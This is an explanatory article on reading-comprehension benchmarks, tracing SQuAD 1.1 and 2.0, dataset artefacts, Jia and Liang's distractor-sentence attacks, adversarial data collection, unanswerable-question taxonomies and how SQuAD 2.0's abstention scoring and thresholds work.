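# Adversarial filtering and unanswerable questions in reading-comprehension benchmarks

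## What is a reading-comprehension benchmark, and why did the early ones become too easy?

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a fixed collection of passages, questions and reference answers used to measure how well a program answers questions about a text. The program receives a passage and a question, and its answer is scored by how closely it matches the reference answer. Such programs go back at least to 1977, according to *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2020). The early collections were small. One from 1999 had 60 children's stories for development and 60 for testing, and its baseline system got 30 to 40% of the answers right. Collections large enough to train neural networks appeared from 2015 onwards, and within a few years the best systems scored as high as people on several of them.

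Designers then made new, harder tests. Some added questions that the passage does not answer, and others kept only the questions that an existing model got wrong. Both methods lowered scores, at least at first. Whether they also made the scores a better measure of reading depends on why the first tests had become easy.

### SQuAD 1.1 and its two scores

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) set the pattern for these benchmarks. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The task is extractive question answering, which means the answer must be a span of text copied from the passage. For example, one paragraph on the weather states that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the correct answer to the question of what causes precipitation to fall is the single word "gravity". Because the questions come without answer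 options, any span in the passage is a possible answer, and a paragraph of 150 words, about average for SQuAD, contains more than 11,000 spans.

Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the questions. Each worker saw a paragraph, had about four minutes to write up to five questions on it, and highlighted the answers. The instructions encouraged workers to use their own words, and the interface disabled copying and pasting. Rajpurkar and colleagues then randomly assigned 80% of the articles to training, 10% to development (checking a model while building it) and 10% to a hidden test set, so no test paragraph comes from an article in the training data. They also collected at least two more answers to each development and test question from other workers, because people often highlight slightly different spans.

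Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers, after the scoring program has dropped punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let precision be the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference answer, and recall the share of the reference words that occur in the model's answer. Then

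F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the reference answer is "New York" and the model returns "New York City". The strings differ, so exact match is 0. Two of the model's three words are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both reference words are in the model's answer, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × (2/3) × 1 / (5/3) = 0.8, or 80 on the usual scale of 100. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

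People score below 100 on these measures. Rajpurkar and colleagues took one worker's answer to each question as the "human" prediction, scored it against the other workers' answers, and got 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on the test set. Most mismatches involved inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". The public leaderboard for version 1.1 later listed human performance as 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1.

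### BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa

The first baseline, a logistic regression over hand-designed features, reached 51.0 F1. Neural networks soon overtook it. Dataset designers later used three of these networks as adversaries, the models whose failures determine which questions enter a dataset.

Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues introduced BiDAF, the weakest model, in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016). It is a recurrent network, which processes text word by word, with an added mechanism that compares every passage word with every question word. For each position in the passage, it outputs the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there. Its word vectors are ready-made, and it learns everything else from the question-answering examples.

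In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained a much larger network on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, hiding 15% of the words and having the network predict them. They needed no questions for this stage. They then fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on examples of one task. For SQuAD, they added only two new vectors, one to score starts of answers and one to score ends, and adjusted all the network's parameters on the training questions. Fine-tuning took about half an hour on a single specialised processor.

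RoBERTa, the strongest of these models, has the same design as BERT but a better training method. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) trained it for longer, in larger batches, and on 160 gigabytes of text, compared with 16 for BERT.

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, trained all three on SQuAD 1.1 and scored them on the same validation questions:

| Model | Year | Parameters | EM | F1 |
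|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 2016 | 2.6 million | 65.5 | 77.5 |
| BERT (large) | 2018 | 340 million | 82.7 | 90.3 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 2019 | 355 million | 86.9 | 93.6 |

Far stronger systems have long since replaced all three models, but at the time scores rose strikingly fast. Already in late 2016, *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival set of questions on news articles, cited this rapid progress as a reason to build harder tests. Two years later, an ensemble of seven BERT models, with some extra training on another question set, reached 87.4 EM and 93.2 F1 on the SQuAD test set, beating the human scores on both measures.

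Claims that a model scored "above human" on SQuAD 1.1 need some care, because the human figure rests on one person's answer per question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) notes that this figure probably understates what people can do. *NewsQA* used another method and measured human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7. Because the human score varies by ten points with the method of measurement, it is a weak threshold for judging models.

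### Matching words and answer types

The more serious doubt was about what the models had learned. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, proposed that a very simple rule could answer many SQuAD questions: choose a span of the type the question asks for, close to words that occur in the question. One of their examples asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage lists two palaces and the church, each followed by its dates in brackets. Since "when" calls for a date, a program can answer correctly by choosing the one beside the church's name, without working out that the brackets give construction dates.

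To test how well a model could do using the rule, they built FastQA, a recurrent network without the complex mechanisms other systems used to compare the question with the passage. A plain version scored 58.2 F1 on the development set. Adding an on/off signal to each passage word, marking whether the word also appears in the question, raised the score to 71.8. The finished system scored 77.1 on the test set, compared with 77.3 for BiDAF.

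They then read through samples of FastQA's answers. The rule covered 44 of 50 correct ones. This alone doesn't show that the model used the rule, since a careful human reader would also look for a date near the church's name. The mistakes are stronger evidence, because about 35 of 55 were what the rule would produce if applied blindly. When asked for the date of Fresno's record low temperature, FastQA returned the date of the record high, which was in the same sentence.

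Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, came at the matter by taking information away. They gave BiDAF only the first few words of each question, a relative of the partial-input baseline, in which a model gets only the question or only the passage. With the full question their BiDAF scored 77.2 F1 on SQuAD. With the first four words it still scored 44.6, and with the first word alone 14.9. For a question on when hackers got into Sony's e-mail system, the word "When" was enough, because the passage contained a single date. They also found that for 76.3% of the questions the answer lay in the passage sentence sharing the most words with the question. BiDAF scored 80.6 F1 on those and 66.4 on the rest. Setting aside every question that either shortcut covered left 15.7% of the data, on which BiDAF managed 45.2. Part of that last drop is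 built in, since BiDAF's own failures on the shortened questions helped to pick out the subset. (The same difficulty returns, on a larger scale, wherever a model's errors select the test.)

Regularities like these are called artefacts. They come from the way people made a dataset, and they let a model answer questions without the skill the test is meant to measure. SQuAD's workers wrote their questions with the paragraph in front of them, and they reused its wording even though copying was disabled. Bartolo and colleagues found that a SQuAD question and its passage share, on average, a run of three consecutive words.

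Another weakness of the format was that every SQuAD 1.1 question was guaranteed to have an answer span in the passage. A model could therefore rank the spans and return the one that seemed most related to the question, without checking that the passage supported the answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang regard this as one root cause of the problem. If the Fresno passage had left out the record low, a model that only ranks spans would still have returned a date, and SQuAD 1.1 had no questions that would have exposed this kind of error.

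### Jia and Liang's added sentences

If a model relies on word overlap and answer type, it should answer incorrectly when the passage includes a sentence that shares words with the question and contains the right type of answer, but does not answer the question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested this by adding one such sentence to the end of the passage and leaving everything else unchanged. Their best-known example asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The passage names John Elway, and a version of BiDAF answered correctly. After they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," the model answered Jeff Dean.

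Their main procedure, AddSent, makes such sentences in four steps:

1. A program alters the question, swapping nouns and adjectives for antonyms and names and numbers for similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the true one, here "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement.
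4. Crowdworkers repair the grammar, and other crowdworkers throw out any sentence that is ungrammatical or that conflicts with the true answer.

This leaves up to five usable sentences per question. AddSent tries each one on the model being tested and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. For the four models that Jia and Liang studied closely, when a model went from right to wrong, its new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. In a harsher variant, the added words did not have to form a sentence, and average F1 on those four models fell to 6.7.

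The drop under AddSent comes partly from the distraction and partly from picking the worst of five sentences. A milder version, AddOneSent, adds one of the approved sentences at random. Its sixteen published scores average about 46.6 F1, so roughly 29 of the 39 lost points come from the presence of a misleading sentence, and the other 10 from choosing it against the particular model. People scored 92.6 on the original questions, 89.2 with a random added sentence and 79.5 with the worst one. Most of the human loss under AddSent is therefore ordinary error, which adds up when only the worst result counts. AddOneSent gives the fairer comparison, with people losing about 3 points and the models about 29.

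Jia and Liang also tested whether training would fix the problem. They generated rough distractor sentences for the SQuAD training set, without having crowdworkers repair them, and trained BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered examples together. F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while the score on ordinary questions fell only from 75.8 to 75.1. But when they changed the attack slightly, using different fake answers and putting the added sentence at the start of the passage, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) reports that a follow-up attack, AddSent-Diverse, varied the sentences more to keep models from learning such superficial clues.

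A rule-based attack exposes a weakness, but the examples it produces are so uniform that a model trained on them can learn the rule instead of the skill. Benchmark designers wanted examples that would stay difficult even after a model had trained on similar ones, so they went back to human writers.

### Two remedies

One remedy is to include questions that the passage does not answer, so that a model must sometimes abstain. Crowdworkers wrote such questions for SQuAD 2.0 (2018), and for each one the passage contains a plausible but wrong span.

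The other approach, adversarial construction, keeps the task the same and uses a model, the adversary, to test which questions are hard enough. Bartolo and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. In adversarial filtering, people or programs produce the questions first, and the designers then discard those the adversary answers correctly. Early examples are SWAG and HellaSwag, which test whether a system can choose a plausible continuation of a text, and the reading-comprehension sets ReCoRD and HotpotQA. With a model in the loop, the adversary answers each question during the writing process, and the writer either sees the result or must keep trying until the adversary fails. Designers used this method to build DROP, Quoref, CODAH and Adversarial NLI.

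*Beat the AI* collects questions that a model fails to answer. A worker reads a passage, types a question and highlights the answer. The model then gives its own answer, and the program computes F1, a measure of word overlap, between the two. If the score is above 40 out of 100, the model's answer counts as correct and the worker has to try again. "New York City" instead of "New York" scores 80, so a worker can't beat the model just because its answer has an extra word.

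This difference affects which questions end up in the test, because a filter can only select from existing questions, whose writers didn't know which questions the adversary would get wrong. A writer in the loop gets feedback after every attempt, so they can look for a weak spot and keep using it.

The idea is older than these datasets, and Bartolo and colleagues trace a first hint of it to 2013. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes an early trial on other language tasks, the *Build It Break It* contest. Teams of "builders" submitted systems, and teams of "breakers" studied the systems' outputs on sample data, then wrote pairs of nearly identical sentences, hoping that a system would get one right and the other wrong. To test a program that judges whether a film review is favourable, they might pair "I love this movie!" with "I'm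 mad for this movie!", where "mad" could pass for a complaint. Unlike writers who only have to make a model fail, breakers had to make a targeted change to a sentence from the supplied data, and the organisers encouraged them to give a reason for each change, so that a failure would point to an identifiable cause.

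## How were SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions made, and how much harder did they make the test?

Rajpurkar and colleagues describe SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions as adversarial because crowdworkers wrote them to look like answerable ones. Unlike the breakers in the *Build It Break It* contest, who studied a system's outputs before writing anything, these workers had no system to study. Nobody tested the questions on a model during the writing or discarded the ones a model got right, so any difficulty they have comes from the instructions and the people who followed them.

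SQuAD 2.0 combines the answerable questions from SQuAD 1.1 with 53,775 unanswerable ones about paragraphs from the same dataset. Rajpurkar and colleagues required each unanswerable question to be relevant to its paragraph, since otherwise a program could spot it by counting shared words. They also required the paragraph to contain a plausible answer, meaning a span of the right type. For example, if the question is which company dates from 1992, the paragraph must mention a company, or a program could abstain merely because it found none. These requirements remove the two clues, shared words and answer type, that Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe had found so effective on SQuAD 1.1.

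Earlier datasets had few unanswerable questions, or had many with no plausible answer. In one set generated automatically from a database of facts, 65% of the unanswerable questions had no plausible answer. The workers who wrote questions for NewsQA saw only a summary of each news article, so some of their questions had no answer in the full text. Only 9.5% of the questions were marked unanswerable, and Rajpurkar and colleagues found that some of those did have answers.

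### What the workers did

Each worker covered a whole article and wrote up to five unanswerable questions per paragraph. The interface showed each paragraph's existing SQuAD 1.1 questions beside it as prompts. The suggested pace was seven minutes per paragraph, and the pay was $10.50 an hour.

The tutorial's instructions were for workers to pick one of these prompts and change it. Its example starts with a paragraph on decentralisation and the question of what decentralisation is "according to the United Nations Development Programme". Replacing the UN body with "the local government", which the paragraph also mentions, makes the question unanswerable from the paragraph. The worker then highlights a plausible answer, in this case the UN body's definition.

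To remove noise, Rajpurkar and colleagues dropped all questions from anyone who had written 25 or fewer on an article, reasoning that people who misunderstood the task tended to quit early. They applied the same rule to the old answerable questions. The rule screens workers, not individual questions, so bad questions from workers who wrote more than 25 remain in the dataset.

The articles kept their places in the training, development and test sets. From the development and test sets, Rajpurkar and colleagues removed every article that had no unanswerable questions, which brought the mix there close to one to one:

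| Set | Articles | Questions | Unanswerable | Share unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 442 | 130,319 | 43,498 | 33% |
| Development | 35 | 11,873 | 5,945 | 50% |
| Test | 28 | 8,862 | 4,332 | 49% |

The workers seem to have followed the tutorial closely. In *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2019) looked for pairs of questions on the same paragraph where one span is the correct answer to one question and the plausible answer to the other. They found 20,240 pairs, covering about 41% of the unanswerable questions in the training and development sets. In one pair, the questions are what organisation runs the public schools in Victoria and what organisation runs the waste management in Victoria. The span for both is "Victoria Department of Education", which is correct only for the schools. On average, it takes 3.5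 edits (presumably of whole words) to turn one question in a pair into the other. Where several pairings were possible, they kept the closest, so this average is lower than it would be for the dataset as a whole.

An unanswerable question that differs from an answerable one by three or four words should be hard to recognise without the paragraph. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, tested this with a partial-input baseline, a version of BERT that received only the question and had to judge whether it was answerable. It was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% for always giving the same verdict. The wording therefore provides some evidence of whether a question is answerable, perhaps because workers added words such as "never" to make questions unanswerable. But the 13-point advantage is modest, and Asai and Choi conclude that most of the unanswerable questions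 do resemble answerable ones.

### The 1937 treaty and the taxonomy

One of the paragraphs comes from the Wikipedia article on the US Endangered Species Act. It lists, in order of date, a 1929 law to protect migratory birds, a "1937 treaty" against hunting two kinds of whale, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" and marked "Bald Eagle Protection Act" as the plausible answer.

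The treaty presumably has a name, and some readers may know it, but it isn't in the paragraph. A model that looks for a name close to the words "1937 treaty" will find the eagle act a few words later. To abstain, it has to detect that this name belongs to the next item in the list, which has its own date. Another worker's question about the same paragraph was which laws faced significant opposition, with "later laws" as the plausible answer. The text contradicts this question, because according to the paragraph these laws met little opposition.

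Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen unanswerable questions from the development set and sorted them by what made them unanswerable:

| Kind | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other missing information | 24% | The text links the Black Death to the bacterium *Y. pestis*; the question is who discovered the bacterium. |
| Swapped name, number or date | 21% | The text gives a sea-level projection from the Third Assessment Report; the question is about the fourth. |
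| Antonym | 20% | The extinction of the dinosaurs let rainforests spread; the question is which extinction led to their decline. |
| Mutual exclusion | 15% | A broadcaster waived a charge for subscribers with two or more premium channels; the question is what it gave away unconditionally. |
| Negation added or removed | 9% | Hospital pharmacies outsource risky preparations; the question is what they have never outsourced. |
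| Impossible condition | 4% | Union troops left Jacksonville, fought a battle and returned; the question is after which battle they left for good. |
| Answerable after all | 7% | (label errors) |

Half the questions in the sample are entity swaps, antonyms or negations. In these, a word or two of the question conflicts with the text, often with a single sentence, so a model can catch the conflict by comparing them carefully, without following the rest of the paragraph. The original labels cover only 100 questions, but a later dataset, *Cause and Rationales for Unanswerability in SQuAD 2.0 Dataset*, uses six classes adapted from them and has 5,818 entity swaps in its training set alone.

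Davis (2021) argues in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* that all six genuine kinds are questions with an invalid premise. This fits the rainforest question, which presupposes a decline that the text contradicts. It fits the largest group less well, because those questions presuppose nothing false. Someone did discover *Y. pestis*, and the 1937 treaty did exist, but their paragraphs don't contain the answers. The difference affects how a system should reply. Davis would have it deny a false premise and, if possible, clear up the confusion behind it, but on SQuAD 2.0 it can only return an empty answer to both kinds.

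Davis also points to questions that a paragraph answers only for readers with the right background knowledge. Workers probably seldom wrote these. For example, the Jacksonville sentence that mentions Union forces and the Battle of Olustee doesn't name the war, but many American readers could name it from those details. People would often disagree about whether such a question is answerable, because that depends on how much knowledge one assumes.

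The label errors limit scores because a reader who correctly answers a question wrongly marked unanswerable gets zero for it. If the 7% rate holds for the test set, about 300 of its 4,332 unanswerable questions are mislabeled, and a flawless reader would lose around 3.4 points and score about 96.6. This estimate is rough because the 7% rate comes from seven cases in a sample of 100, and the true rate could plausibly be half or double that.

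### Thresholds and scoring

A system for SQuAD 2.0 has to produce a span and also decide whether to return it. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested three existing model designs that estimate the probability of each possible span and the probability that the question is unanswerable. Each model abstains when the no-answer probability is above a threshold. For each model, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the development set and kept it fixed for the test set.

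Tuning the threshold worked slightly better than taking whichever output the model rated most probable. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest this may be because the training and test sets have different proportions of unanswerable questions. One in three training questions is unanswerable, compared with nearly one in two test questions, so a model learns to answer too often for the test. Tuning the threshold corrects for that.

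In BERT, Devlin and colleagues handled abstention with almost no extra machinery. The input to BERT begins with a special marker, and they treated "no answer" as a span that starts and ends on this marker. The model scores it in the same way as any other span. Let *s*(null) be its score and *s*(best) the score of the best real span. The system returns the real span only if

*s*(best) > *s*(null) + τ,

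where τ is the threshold, again tuned for F1 on the development set. Suppose the best span scores 7.1 and the marker 6.4. With τ = 0 the system answers, and with τ = 1 it abstains, since 7.1 is less than 7.4.

On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns full marks on both exact match and F1, and predicting any span earns zero. Abstaining on an answerable question also earns zero. The official scoring script includes a search for the best threshold, the no-answer probability above which a system should abstain. The search starts from a system that abstains on everything and so has one point for each unanswerable question. It then lets the system answer one more question at a time, from the lowest no-answer probability to the highest. Answering an answerable question adds its F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and answering an unanswerable one subtracts the point it had earned.

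If two of four questions are unanswerable, a model that abstains on all four starts with a total of 2. Its most confident answer is to an answerable question and is fully correct, which raises the total to 3. Its second is to an unanswerable question, which lowers the total to 2. The third is to an answerable question and earns 0.8, for a total of 2.8, and the fourth is to an unanswerable question, which lowers the total to 1.8. The highest total was 3, after one answer, so the score is 75 out of 100. At that threshold, the model abstains on a question it would have answered nearly right, because a threshold low enough to include that answer would also include the more confident answer to an unanswerable question.

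For the test set as a whole, let *A* be the average F1 on the 4,530 answerable questions, with abstentions counted as zero, and *U* the percentage of the 4,332 unanswerable questions on which the system abstains. Then

F1 = (4,530 × *A* + 4,332 × *U*) / 8,862 ≈ 0.511 × *A* + 0.489 × *U*.

A program that abstains on every question has *A* = 0 and *U* = 100, and it scores 48.9. The best of the three designs had scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1. If it kept that score on the answerable questions but never abstained, it would get 0.511 × 85.8, or about 44, which is lower than the score for abstaining on every question.

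### From 85.8 to 66.3

The three designs were a version of BiDAF with a no-answer option; DocQA, a somewhat stronger network; and DocQA with ELMo, a set of word vectors from a pre-trained language model that vary with the surrounding sentence. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained all three on SQuAD 2.0 and compared their test F1 with published results for similar models on SQuAD 1.1:

| | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | Fall |
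|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF with no-answer option | 77.3 | 62.1 | 15.2 |
| DocQA | 81.0 | 62.3 | 18.7 |
| DocQA + ELMo | 85.8 | 66.3 | 19.5 |
| People | 91.2 | 89.5 | 1.7 |

DocQA with ELMo scored 19.5 points lower on SQuAD 2.0 than on SQuAD 1.1. This drop understates the change, because a system that leaves every question unanswered scores 0 on SQuAD 1.1 and 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0. DocQA with ELMo covered 94% of the distance from that baseline to the human score on the old test, but 43% on the new one, where it scored 17.4 points above the baseline and 23.2 points below humans.

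The overall F1 of 66.3 also doesn't show how the system did on answerable and unanswerable questions separately. If its F1 on the answerable questions had stayed at 85.8, it would have needed to abstain on only about 46% of the unanswerable ones to reach that total. But it must have withheld some correct answers too, so its score on answerable questions was probably lower and its rate of correct abstention higher. The scoring script reports both scores, which are more informative than the total.

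Human performance was measured differently on the two versions. For SQuAD 1.1, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answer to each question against the others'. For SQuAD 2.0, they collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took a majority vote, which removes individual slips. Ties went to answering over abstaining and to shorter answers over longer ones. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, agree with Rajpurkar and colleagues that scoring one person's answers probably underestimates human performance. They add that modest pay may have lowered human performance on both versions. The suggested pace was also quick, at five questions in two minutes for SQuAD 1.1 and one minute per question for SQuAD 2.0.

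People may therefore have lost more than 1.7 points when the test changed, and the increase in the gap between people and the best model, from 5.4 points to 23.2, is somewhat overstated. But the gap did widen, because even if a vote had given people a perfect 100 on SQuAD 1.1, the best model would have trailed them by 14.2 points there, far less than 23.2.

Human exact match rose between the versions, from 82.3 to 86.9, partly because of the vote and partly because of the format. Two people may highlight slightly different spans when a question is answerable, but their responses match exactly when both abstain.

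The plausible answers seem to have worked as distractors. When a model gave an answer to an unanswerable question in the development set, that answer exactly matched the span the worker had marked as plausible 49 to 55% of the time, depending on the model. For people the figure was 46%. These rates are consistent with tempting distractors, but if a paragraph contains only one date, any model that answers a "when" question will probably choose it, even if the model gives that date a low score. Some of the human "errors" may also be correct answers, if the question was answerable after all and the worker's distractor was the right answer.

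### Would a program have written questions as hard?

Paying people to write 53,775 unanswerable questions is worthwhile only if cheaper methods produce an easier test. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared SQuAD 2.0 with data made by two such methods. One pairs an existing question with a different paragraph from the same article, chosen by TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. The other uses Jia and Liang's rules to alter the question, for instance by swapping a name.

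For a fair comparison, they generated training questions only for the 285 training articles that have unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. They then tested on the SQuAD 2.0 development articles, with the same answerable questions and roughly one unanswerable question for each. The scores are development F1:

| | TF-IDF | Rule-based | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF with no-answer option | 76.6 | 84.8 | 62.6 |
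| DocQA | 79.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 |
| DocQA + ELMo | 83.0 | 89.6 | 67.6 |

The best model did 15.4 points worse on the human-written questions than on the TF-IDF ones, and 22 points worse than on the rule-based ones. The TF-IDF method is weak because an article has few paragraphs to choose from, so the substitute is often barely relevant to the question and may not contain a plausible answer.

The rule-based result is more surprising. A question with one name swapped is still about its paragraph, and the original answer remains plausible, so these questions largely meet both of Rajpurkar and colleagues' requirements. Yet they were the easiest of all. The score of 89.6 was even higher than the 85.8 that the same design got on SQuAD 1.1, which suggests that the added questions were very easy. Relevance and a plausible answer are evidently not enough to make a question hard for a model that has trained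 on others like it. The workers added variety. A network can learn a handful of substitution rules from examples, just as the retrained BiDAF had learned to ignore Jia and Liang's added sentences, but the human questions stayed difficult for models trained on tens of thousands of them.

That advantage came partly from technique. A year later, Zhu and colleagues trained a network on matched pairs of questions to turn answerable ones into unanswerable ones, and added its output to the SQuAD 2.0 training data. F1 rose from 81.3 to 83.0 for the large BERT model and from 77.4 to 79.3 for the smaller one. The workers' edits were therefore regular enough for a network to imitate usefully, though the generated questions may still be easier than human-written ones when used as a test.

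### Ten months to the human score

The public leaderboard that Stanford keeps for SQuAD 2.0 gives a date for each entry. An ensemble, in this table, is a group of models whose outputs a system combines:

| Date | System | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2018 | DocQA + ELMo | 63.372 | 66.251 |
| 13 September 2018 | nlnet | 74.272 | 77.052 |
| 8 November 2018 | BERT | 80.005 | 83.061 |
| 20 March 2019 | BERT + DAE + AoA (ensemble) | 87.147 | 89.474 |
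| 20 July 2019 | RoBERTa | 86.820 | 89.795 |
| 18 September 2019 | ALBERT (ensemble) | 89.731 | 92.215 |
| 4 June 2021 | IE-Net (ensemble) | 90.939 | 93.214 |
| | *People* | *86.831* | *89.452* |

In March 2019, an ensemble from a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and iFLYTEK became the first entry to beat the human score on both exact match and F1. Its F1 margin was 0.022 points, equivalent to about two of the test's 8,862 questions. Four months later, RoBERTa passed the human F1 as a single model but fell just short on exact match. Within a week, another single model, UPM, had passed the human score on both.

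*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) compares these ten months with the 25 that systems needed on SQuAD 1.1, where F1 rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the human score of 91.22 in September 2018. The starting scores were almost the same on both tests. Timing is a simpler explanation for the faster progress on SQuAD 2.0 than the idea that learning to abstain was easier. BERT appeared after systems had passed the human score on SQuAD 1.1, but only five months after SQuAD 2.0 was released.

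BERT's result supports this reading. Over the summer of 2018, several teams had built components specifically for abstention. U-Net, for example, had one component to point to an answer, another to point to "no answer", and a third to verify the choice, and it reached about 75 F1. BERT decided whether to abstain with a single comparison of scores and reached 83.1, five points above the best earlier system. Most of that gain must have come from pre-training on ordinary text, since Devlin and colleagues had added so little for abstention. Later teams returned to special components, and many leaderboard entries from 2019 and 2020 have "verifier" in their names.

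When Declerck and colleagues checked the leaderboard for their 2023 paper, the human score had fallen to about 30th place, 4.1 points of exact match behind the leader. They also cite a test in which an early ChatGPT, with no fine-tuning on the task, did 20% worse than the best systems on SQuAD 2.0. The specialised systems had 130,319 training examples, from which they could learn how long a span to return and which kinds of questions the workers treated as unanswerable.

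Progress had slowed well before then. The best F1 rose from 78.0 to 92.2 between early November 2018 and September 2019, then gained only one more point by June 2021. There was little room left for improvement. Asai and Choi found that Retro-Reader, one of the leading systems of 2020, correctly judged whether a question was answerable 94.1% of the time when given the paragraph. If about 7% of the unanswerable questions do have answers, a perfect reader would agree with the labels only about 96.5% of the time.

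## Does abstaining correctly on SQuAD 2.0 show that a model knows when it cannot answer?

SQuAD 2.0 tests only one of several reasons why a question may have no answer. A system like Retro-Reader, which nearly always judges answerability correctly on this benchmark, may therefore not recognize questions that are unanswerable for other reasons.

### Four kinds of unanswerable question

Three of the examples below come from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of abstention tests. The Harry Potter question is a real search query that Asai and Choi discuss.

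| Why there is no answer | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The passage does not state it | A passage lists the University of Chicago's events in January, May and summer; the question is what the university holds every February. | A fuller passage |
| The question has a false premise | Which Harry Potter film came out in 2008? (None did, because the sixth film moved to 2009.) | Correcting the question |
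| Nobody knows | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | Waiting |
| This model does not know | What is the audience score of the latest season of a television series, if the season came out after the model's training ended? | Newer training data or a web search |

SQuAD 2.0 tests whether the passage states the answer. Some of its questions also have a false premise, as Davis pointed out, but the passage contradicts the premise, so a model can detect it by comparing the question with the text. For the Harry Potter question, by contrast, a model without a list of the films has to know when they came out.

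Whether a passage states an answer doesn't depend on who is reading, so one set of labels works for every model. But models differ in what they know, so researchers have to question each model to label which questions are beyond its knowledge. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods, including one in which the researchers had a model answer each question 256 times and marked the question as beyond its knowledge if every answer was wrong.

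On SQuAD 2.0, a model must abstain when the passage doesn't state the answer, even if it learned that answer in training, such as the name of the 1937 whaling treaty. It can also answer correctly while knowing nothing about the subject if the passage states the answer. When choosing their datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues rejected a version of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, because many of its "unanswerable" queries could be answered without the passage. They also left out SelfAware, an early test from 2023, because it mixes several kinds of unknown question without labelling them.

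### What the scoring rewards

On SQuAD 2.0, abstaining earns full marks if the question is unanswerable and nothing if it is answerable. Let *u* be the probability that the question is unanswerable, given everything the model can tell from the question and passage. Let *f* be the F1 that the model's best span can expect if the question does have an answer. The expected score is *u* for abstaining and (1 − *u*) × *f* for answering, so the model should answer when

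(1 − *u*) × *f* > *u*.

If the model always finds the right span when there is one, *f* is 1 and the break-even point is *u* = 1/2.

Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to the passage containing the answer, but its best span has only a 10% chance of being right if so, and a wrong span earns nothing. Answering has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, and abstaining has 0.05. Guessing therefore scores better on average, even though the guess will be wrong more than nine times in ten. On an answerable question, a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, so the scoring gives a model no incentive to abstain when it has low confidence in its span but high confidence that the passage contains an answer.

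A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Pan and colleagues analyse a rule that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If *p* is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so a model should abstain whenever *p* is below 0.5. The model in the example would abstain. If the penalty is *k* points instead of one, the threshold is *k*/(*k* + 1), or 90% for a penalty of nine.

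The SQuAD 2.0 rule has another consequence, because *u* depends on how common unanswerable questions are. Let π be their share of the test. Let *L* be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more often the clues the model sees occur with unanswerable questions than with answerable ones. By Bayes' rule,

*u* / (1 − *u*) = *L* × π / (1 − π).

With *f* = 1, the model should answer when the left side is below 1, which means *L* is below (1 − π)/π. A question whose clues point slightly towards "unanswerable" might have *L* = 1.5. If a third of the questions are unanswerable, as in SQuAD 2.0's training set, *u* is 43% and the model should answer. If half are, as in the test set, *u* is 60% and it should abstain, even though it has read the same words.

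For a model whose no-answer probabilities are accurate for the training mix of one third, the best thresholds would be:

| Share of unanswerable questions in use | Break-even *L* | Abstain if the model's no-answer probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 82% |
| 33% | 2 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 33% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 11% |

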